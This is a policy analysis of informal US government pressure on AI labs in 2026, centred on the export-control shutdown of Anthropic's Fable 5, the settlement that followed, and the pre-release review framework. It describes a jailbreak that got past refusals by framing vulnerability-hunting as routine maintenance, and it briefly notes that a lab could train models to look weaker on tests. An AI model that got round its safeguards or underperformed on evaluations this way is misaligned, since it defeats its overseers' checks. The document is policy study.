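Political scientists call the possibility of government intervention behind a voluntary scheme the "shadow of hierarchy". *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines environmental self-regulation in two European industries and finds that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the companies had headed off the legislation, the threat weakened, and the two industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. For AI labs, the danger is that a lab's promise prevents a law and the lab then loses interest in keeping the promise.

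A credible threat of legislation sometimes fails to secure even a promise. Meyer examined the intermodal transport industry, which moves goods by a combination of ships, trains and lorries. Companies believed that the European Commission would legislate if they did not regulate themselves, but the threat did not have the predicted effect.

### Tim Wu's defence of threats

These models explain why threats work, but not whether officials should make them. Wu argues that they sometimes should, when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. If an agency makes a formal rule too early, it may write a bad one, which could last for years and tie up the courts. If it does nothing, the industry may settle into harmful habits before the public has any say. A threat lets officials act quickly, and Wu thinks they can usually withdraw it if it proves unnecessary. Wu finds threats much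 harder to justify in mature industries. AI is still changing quickly, and Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has made a similar case against fixed legislation.

Brito replies that Wu offers a false choice, because officials who lack facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency procedures to make a rule. Brito also argues that officials who know too little to write a good rule know too little to make a good threat. Wu could answer that a mistaken threat does less damage than a mistaken rule, but this is true only if companies can safely ignore the threat, and threats are designed so that they usually cannot.

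Brito's main example is the company behind Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. Children had swallowed magnets and suffered intestinal blockages. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company in 2010, the company changed its labels, added warnings and cooperated in a voluntary recall. According to Brito, the commission's threats still eventually drove the company out of business. The case suggests that complying with one request may not protect a company from the next, though it does not prove that the commission was wrong to act, since the danger to children was real.

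Wu and Brito also disagree about how much to trust officials. Wu admits that the method depends on trusting agencies to represent the public's interest, and that officials can abuse it. He therefore lists uses he would presume abusive, such as threats meant to avoid limits that Congress has placed on an agency's power. Brito objects that nobody would enforce the list, and that one of Wu's own favourite examples, Michael Powell's speech on "Internet Freedoms", would fail this test. Brito's objection is serious for AI because, as the $60 million example shows, a lab can have an incentive to agree to a bad request.

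In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) concludes that officials should use informal threats only as a short step towards legally binding action. Decades ago, the FDA relied on such threats to deal with computerised medical devices. The threats became outdated as computers changed, but the agency did not replace them with anything better. The Federal Communications Commission also began with threats over internet service, but soon turned them into binding rules.

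The most convincing position for AI is that Wu's argument can justify an urgent phone call about a model nobody has seen before. The argument weakens each time officials handle another release the same way, because by then they have had time to learn the facts and write down a procedure.

### What makes a threat weaker

A threat is less believable when officials disagree. If the Treasury wants a delay and another office opposes it, the lab may doubt that any order will follow. Suppose this doubt halves the chance of an order in the example, from 30% to 15%. Refusing would still cost an expected $80 million, so the lab would still agree to the $60 million delay.

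Doubtful legal authority reduces the expected cost of an order, because a court may block it. If the lab expected a court to cut the damage from $400 million to $200 million, the expected cost of refusing would again be $80 million. But if the officials were also divided, that cost would fall to 0.15 × $200 million + $20 million = $50 million, and the lab would refuse.

A lab can also take its case to the public, which forces officials to defend the request. OpenAI did so mildly when it objected to the process in its launch announcement. Some members of Congress sympathized with such complaints, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, who told Axios that there was "far too much confusion with the White House's AI vetting process". Public criticism works best for a lab that people already trust on safety. A lab with a poor record may only draw attention to the danger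 that worried officials.

A company can win in court. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that Comcast, a large internet provider, had violated a policy statement based largely on Powell's "Internet Freedoms". Comcast sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling because the commission had no authority over Comcast's internet service. Madison River, the small telephone company the commission had investigated earlier, had settled within weeks. Comcast could keep selling the same internet connections after its case ended, but by the time an AI lab had spent two years in court to win the right to release a model, its competitors would long since have released better ones.

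## What happened when officials told Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5?

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic kept its two newest models online past a government deadline. The Commerce Department responded that evening by imposing a licence requirement, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Most of the public record consists of Anthropic's own posts and the recollections of unnamed people on either side.

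### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards only to members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it provides its Mythos models to selected organisations.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of what followed, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call on an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to raise it with Bessent at the Treasury, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that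 at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Amodei argued over several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei during one of the calls that this was a bad decision.

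Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

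The letter restricted foreigners' access to the models, but Americans lost access too. Export officials count sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which they call a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a Canadian engineer in Chicago as well as one in Toronto.

Anthropic already barred use from China. A lab can estimate a customer's location from their internet connection, but it can't determine their citizenship that way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

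The worldwide shutdown was technically Anthropic's decision, but the company had little choice. Checking the passports of its huge number of customers would have taken far longer than an evening, and any mistake could have brought penalties. The department could have written a narrower order from the start, exempting approved organisations and their foreign employees as it did two weeks later.

The shutdown froze developers' automated jobs halfway through, Axios reported, and companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

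### The conflicting accounts

The two sides disagree about three things that matter for judging the order.

| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic have? | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking it to pull the model, an official told Axios | A call at 1 p.m. allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat, a company source told Axios |
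| How serious was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, officials maintained, according to Herrera and Nolan | It involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", according to Anthropic |
| Had earlier distrust already decided the matter? | The National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan | Officials knew about the release in advance and did not object, a source close to the company told Axios |

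The accounts of Friday afternoon are compatible. If the call came at 1 p.m., the deadline expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Officials evidently kept talking after the deadline, so "hours" of persuasion is a fair description. The accounts conflict over the morning. An official said the talks took place early on Friday, while Anthropic's side says it had no sign of a national security concern before the call.

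Even by the administration's account, Anthropic had less than a day to fix the model or withdraw it. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing a problem of this type would take weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Nobody could have fixed the model in 90 minutes, so Anthropic had little choice but to withdraw it.

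People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch a few days before the release. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, telling Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's jailbreak research at the time. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that researchers gave the models software with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders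 need this kind of help every day.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws, and not this code.

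The administration may have had another reason for alarm. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how to measure danger. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it, while officials seem to have judged it by what else someone might obtain. One official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level that Mythos had set. On that view, a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model is worse than the same gap in a weaker one, even if both produce the same output in a test.

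Anthropic sets its classifiers, the programs that screen each conversation, to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A user who tricks the classifiers may get through only with requests in this margin. Anthropic believes that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was of this minor type.

The evidence favours Anthropic on this jailbreak, although most of it comes through Anthropic. The company chose Moussouris as a reader and ran the comparison itself. It is also the source for the claim that the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

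That opinion is hard to reconcile with the government's later explanation. Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When then asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the place where such assessments happen, according to S&P Global. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were so strong, officials may have worried less about the jailbreak than about who had access to the models.

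**Earlier distrust**

Project Glasswing began in April with 12 American partners, then added about 40 more US software companies. The government later approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but the company then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name them, and the administration began to review export controls during the delay, according to a Washington Post account summarised in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

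One new member was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, Wired identified it as SK Telecom and reported that the White House had the carrier's access revoked days before the shutdown. SK Telecom said the suspicion was baseless. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked, but dated the request several weeks earlier.

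This history helps explain why the order included Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is an odd reason to restrict a product that had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected partners. The restriction makes more sense if officials no longer trusted Anthropic to select those partners. A simpler possible explanation is that the department wanted to control both products because they run on the same model.

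The Post's story moved attention away from Amazon, whose executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper. The Post disclosed this connection, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also notes it. But Wired's reporting supports part of the Post's story. A person close to the administration told Wired that a "confluence of events" had persuaded the White House that it could not trust Anthropic with its most advanced technology, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

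Officials were probably already considering export controls but had not decided on them. They knew about the June 9 launch and could have stopped it if they had already decided. Amazon's finding gave the people who wanted controls an urgent reason to act. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

### Two weeks of talks

By Sunday, June 14, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. Sacks wrote that weekend that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" and that the problem should be easy to resolve. The talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts from that week, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model.

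The mood improved after Anthropic changed negotiators. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction. The subject of the talks seems to have changed too. By June 18, Politico was reporting work on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were, so officials probably no longer expected Anthropic to prevent every jailbreak.

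In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, as Mayer Brown notes, but did not release Fable 5. A day later, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had still not approved Fable 5's return, although other agencies had concluded it would be safe, Axios reported.

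Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's private letter of June 30, which Reuters saw, reads more like a settlement. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

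Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

- **New safeguards.** The company trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older model.
- **Early government access.** Before releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will let government partners test both the model and its safeguards. Its engineers will work alongside the testers.
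- **Reporting.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on threats before publishing them.
- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** Anthropic will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all leading labs. It is also drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

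Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as partly a continuation of that work. But cooperation was now linked to a sanction, which was the more important change. Lutnick's terms also covered models that did not yet exist, so a dispute about two products gave the government a say in future releases.

The new classifier made Fable 5 somewhat less useful. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government got the safeguards changed, but if Anthropic's tests are right, the change did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere.

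Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to settle. It had recently filed for a stock market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials would switch off its models again, could have obstructed the listing.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

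In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with available tools | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
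| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance when nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

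Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In another example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious before the flaw became public in December 2021. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

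The jailbreak that Amazon found, which led to Fable 5's shutdown, would probably also rate CJS-0, the lowest category on the scale. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the jailbreak provided no capability gain. Assessors could still have used their discretion to raise the rating.

That result suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale, and officials have some reason to be wary of it. Because the scale compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, scores will fall as more labs release powerful models, even if the total danger is rising. The draft also does not set the level at which a government should intervene, which was the main dispute in June.

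Work on a common standard continued into the autumn. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, proposed a system that rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is based on CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws.

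### Amazon's route to the cabinet

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, belonged to the first group of Glasswing partners and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It also develops its own AI models.

Amazon might gain from the loss of Fable 5 as a competitor but would lose as an investor and reseller, so these interests do not reveal its motive. Jassy may not have wanted or expected the order. People familiar with the conversation said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, but the government then restricted only Anthropic's.

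It is also unclear who started the exchange. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, while the sources in Herrera and Nolan's account say Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Both versions could be true if officials made a general request and Jassy answered it at the first opportunity.

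Whatever the motive, this was a poor way to assess a technical finding. Amazon's researchers had documented their tests, but the government was responding to a warning given in a phone call between a chief executive and a treasury secretary, neither of whom had run the tests. CAISI, which belonged to the department that issued the order, had the expertise to repeat them, but a day was very little time to do so.

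Jassy's position also drew unusual attention to the finding. An independent researcher with the same results could not have reached Bessent in an afternoon, and might have struggled to reach the right person at a lab. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that most labs exclude jailbreaks from the programmes outsiders use to report security problems. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also report it to other affected companies.

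A reporting programme would not have changed much in this case, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding. But no office was responsible for checking such a finding before a cabinet member acted.

### Were officials prudent or arbitrary?

Anthropic's own warnings support the view that officials acted prudently. The company had repeatedly described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and had presented Fable 5 as safe because of its safeguards. When a major technology company reported a way around those safeguards, officials had good reason to be alarmed. They could not know within a day whether the gap was as narrow as Amodei claimed. Anthropic could restore the model if withdrawing it proved to be a mistake, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Officials also say they asked the company to act before they ordered it to,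 and they lifted the controls after 18 days.

Critics reply that the order did not match the danger, since it did not cover comparable models from other labs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allied governments needed the models for their own defence. The department did not formally consult other agencies, and Kessler said it was not required to. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of caution about national security.

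The case for prudence is convincing for the first few days. A short pause would have given CAISI time to repeat Amazon's tests on several models. Anthropic might have been wiser to offer one, though that would have meant withdrawing a product over a threat that officials had not explained. The later delay is harder to defend. Anthropic's engineers reached Washington two days after the order, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted another 16 days. Part of that time went into building the new classifier, so stubbornness alone does not explain the delay. But the government did not publish a standard that the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fable 5 returned because it had become safer or because Anthropic had become more cooperative.

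The settlement may also discourage candour. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned in June that the order could make labs less open with the government about their models. Anthropic has since promised to report significant jailbreaks to officials who can reimpose the controls if circumstances change, so reporting faithfully gives them more reasons to do so.

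## How did officials come to influence model releases in advance?

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Fifteen months later, the administration was planning to examine powerful models before their release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, written by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, traces the change to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

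Mythos probably sped up a change that had already begun. In early May, Axios reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. One source said work on the plan had started before Mythos came out. But the plan covered only governments' own use of AI, and Mythos made officials worry about how people outside government would use it.

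When Anthropic proposed to widen access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Platformer reported that officials also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and that many customers, which Anthropic denied. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the result as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Officials were influencing who could use an American model several weeks before they asked OpenAI to limit a launch in June.

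Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who should test the models, according to a *Washington Post* report that Kahn cites. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was signing testing agreements with more labs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

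### The signing that Trump called off

By the third week of May, the White House had drafted an executive order under which labs could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. But technology companies had pushed to cut the period to 14 days, according to press reports summarised in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026).

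Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, acknowledge that a lab that submits its model for testing will release it later than one that does not. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If companies had submitted each of those models for the full 90 days, the testers would have had about six to examine at any time. A 30-day limit would reduce that to about two.

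Industry had other doubts. A source told Axios that a lab might be unable to share a model with allied governments' testers while the US government was examining it (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The source also questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on security flaws, which other agencies usually handled.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an order on May 21. It called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

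David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, called Trump that morning. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks now warned that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

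The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI, is less clear. The *Washington Post* reported that their calls helped change Trump's mind, and Semafor's sources also credited them. Semafor added that the campaign had won over officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. Musk called the story false and said that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Axios reported that both men and Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but that timing does not show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before or after the decision.

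Informal pressure therefore worked in both directions. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the order's text with one another and briefing the labs, but a former adviser who could phone the president was able to stop it in a morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that this was self-defeating for opponents of regulation, because without an order the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case.

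Other supporters of the president wanted the opposite. That week, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release. A poll of Republican voters for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79% favoured government testing before release.

### What Trump signed on June 2

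Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a revised order in private. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

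The benchmark measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition concerns only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model as covered.

The framework is meant to let a lab do the following:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
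- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the lab gives the model to its trusted partners, though many news reports describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. If a lab gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public would get the model about six weeks after the government did.

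The order also sets no standard that a model must meet. It leaves open what should happen if the testers find something alarming, and whether "access" means using the model over the internet or holding a copy of its weights.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary formally joined the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

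Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in the section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning official permission before release. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeated this point and Wiles's remark about winners and losers. But the government was still to help decide which companies received the best models first.

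The disclaimer protects labs less than it seems to. It applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could still restrict a model as an export, and it did so with Anthropic's Fable 5 ten days later. A further clause, standard in executive orders, prevents companies from using the order to claim any right against the government in court. A lab that believed officials were in effect requiring a licence therefore could not sue just because they had ignored the disclaimer.

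### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6 until the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office requested a limited release, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. The agencies were still working on the testing framework, so the two offices were asking for something like its trusted-partner stage before that stage had rules.

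OpenAI's own tests gave mixed evidence of danger. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with an early version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. But it did not reach the level OpenAI classes as critical for cybersecurity. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

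In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request. It also cited its uncertainty about how people might use the model as one reason for a phased release. If Politico is right about the original plan, the government's request was probably the decisive reason.

Altman and Lutnick discussed the model on Wednesday, June 24, and unnamed sources have given two versions of the conversation. One source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In the harsher version, reported by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick warned Altman not to release it without approval.

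The two versions differ more in tone than in substance. Even in the milder one, less than two weeks after signing the order against Anthropic, the official asked whether the government had approved a product that did not legally need approval. A chief executive could reasonably take the question as a warning.

Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Next Web. Publicly, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan reported that the company also described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

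The difference between feedback and approval matters if the government objects to a customer. It is not publicly known whether officials rejected anyone or whether OpenAI ever overruled them. Altman's remark to staff is probably the better guide to how OpenAI understood the arrangement, since the company had an obvious reason to soften its public statements. Bloomberg, as cited by The Stack, reported that about 20 partners initially received the model through Amazon's cloud service.

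In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that OpenAI had told the government the limited release was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. In its announcement, OpenAI said such limits kept the best tools from developers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems.

Altman's estimate for the wider release was accurate. The preview began on June 26, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after more testing by CAISI. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official denied this.

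The official had little choice but to deny that the White House had approved the release, because approval would have been the kind of permission that the president's order had disclaimed a month earlier. The denial is legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of officials approving individual customers.

The table compares the order with what happened to GPT-5.6.

| Step | June 2 order | GPT-5.6 |
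|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models need checks | The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold | A source told Axios that the model was "Mythos-like" |
| Choosing early customers | The lab and the government choose together | OpenAI supplied names, and the government gave feedback or approval |
| Length of the partner stage | No limit | 13 days |
| Public release | No government permission needed | OpenAI went ahead after further tests and, by one account, a green light |

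Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without an order, the government would deal with models through back channels. In June the government had an order but still dealt with OpenAI by telephone. The framework was not ready, which may excuse this one case, but officials and OpenAI thereby set a precedent before anyone had written the rules.

### The August framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that the White House and the labs were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who should have access to new models. *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), which relayed the report, said an announcement could come within a week, but none came. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed basic open questions,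 including which models the framework would cover and whether it was really voluntary.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Regulators often ask companies to comment on a rule, but here neither the draft nor the edits were public, so outsiders could not judge whether the labs had fixed practical problems or weakened the tests.

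On Monday, August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents or name the companies that had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Government staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies as attendees. Google was also due to attend, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). The discussion was to focus on how the government measures models' hacking abilities, which had become more urgent because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies'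 systems.

Forlini's sources described the text at the meeting as the current draft, although the White House had called it complete. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

#### What stayed secret

Trump's order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which the White House still chose not to publish. The official told Axios that the lack of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

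The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret: if the test tasks became public, a lab could train a model to look weaker on them, and attackers might learn which abilities the government fears most. But officials could have published the rest of the framework, such as the length of a review, the protection of a lab's trade secrets and the way the government chooses trusted partners, without revealing any test questions.

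Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Secrecy may also favour the largest companies, because a small company cannot plan a release around rules it has never read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. But officials did discuss open-source models in the August meetings, and Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates such models,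 sent staff.

#### Who joined, and what happened to later models

An article on the AI Now Institute's website names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had edited the draft. Companies can attend a meeting without committing to submit their models, so fewer may be actively participating than either description suggests.

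Before the framework was finished, Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, as it disclosed on July 21. Unlike OpenAI, Google faced no publicly reported request to limit its customers.

By October, the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, although the June order had put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of designing them. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which new models it covers. They learn about a review only if the lab or an official discloses it, as Google did in July, so a model released without an announced review may still have gone through one.

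### What could a lab expect if it declined?

Submitting a model under the June order is voluntary in the sense that no law requires it and the order contains no penalty for refusing. But a lab deciding whether to refuse would also consider what happened to Anthropic.

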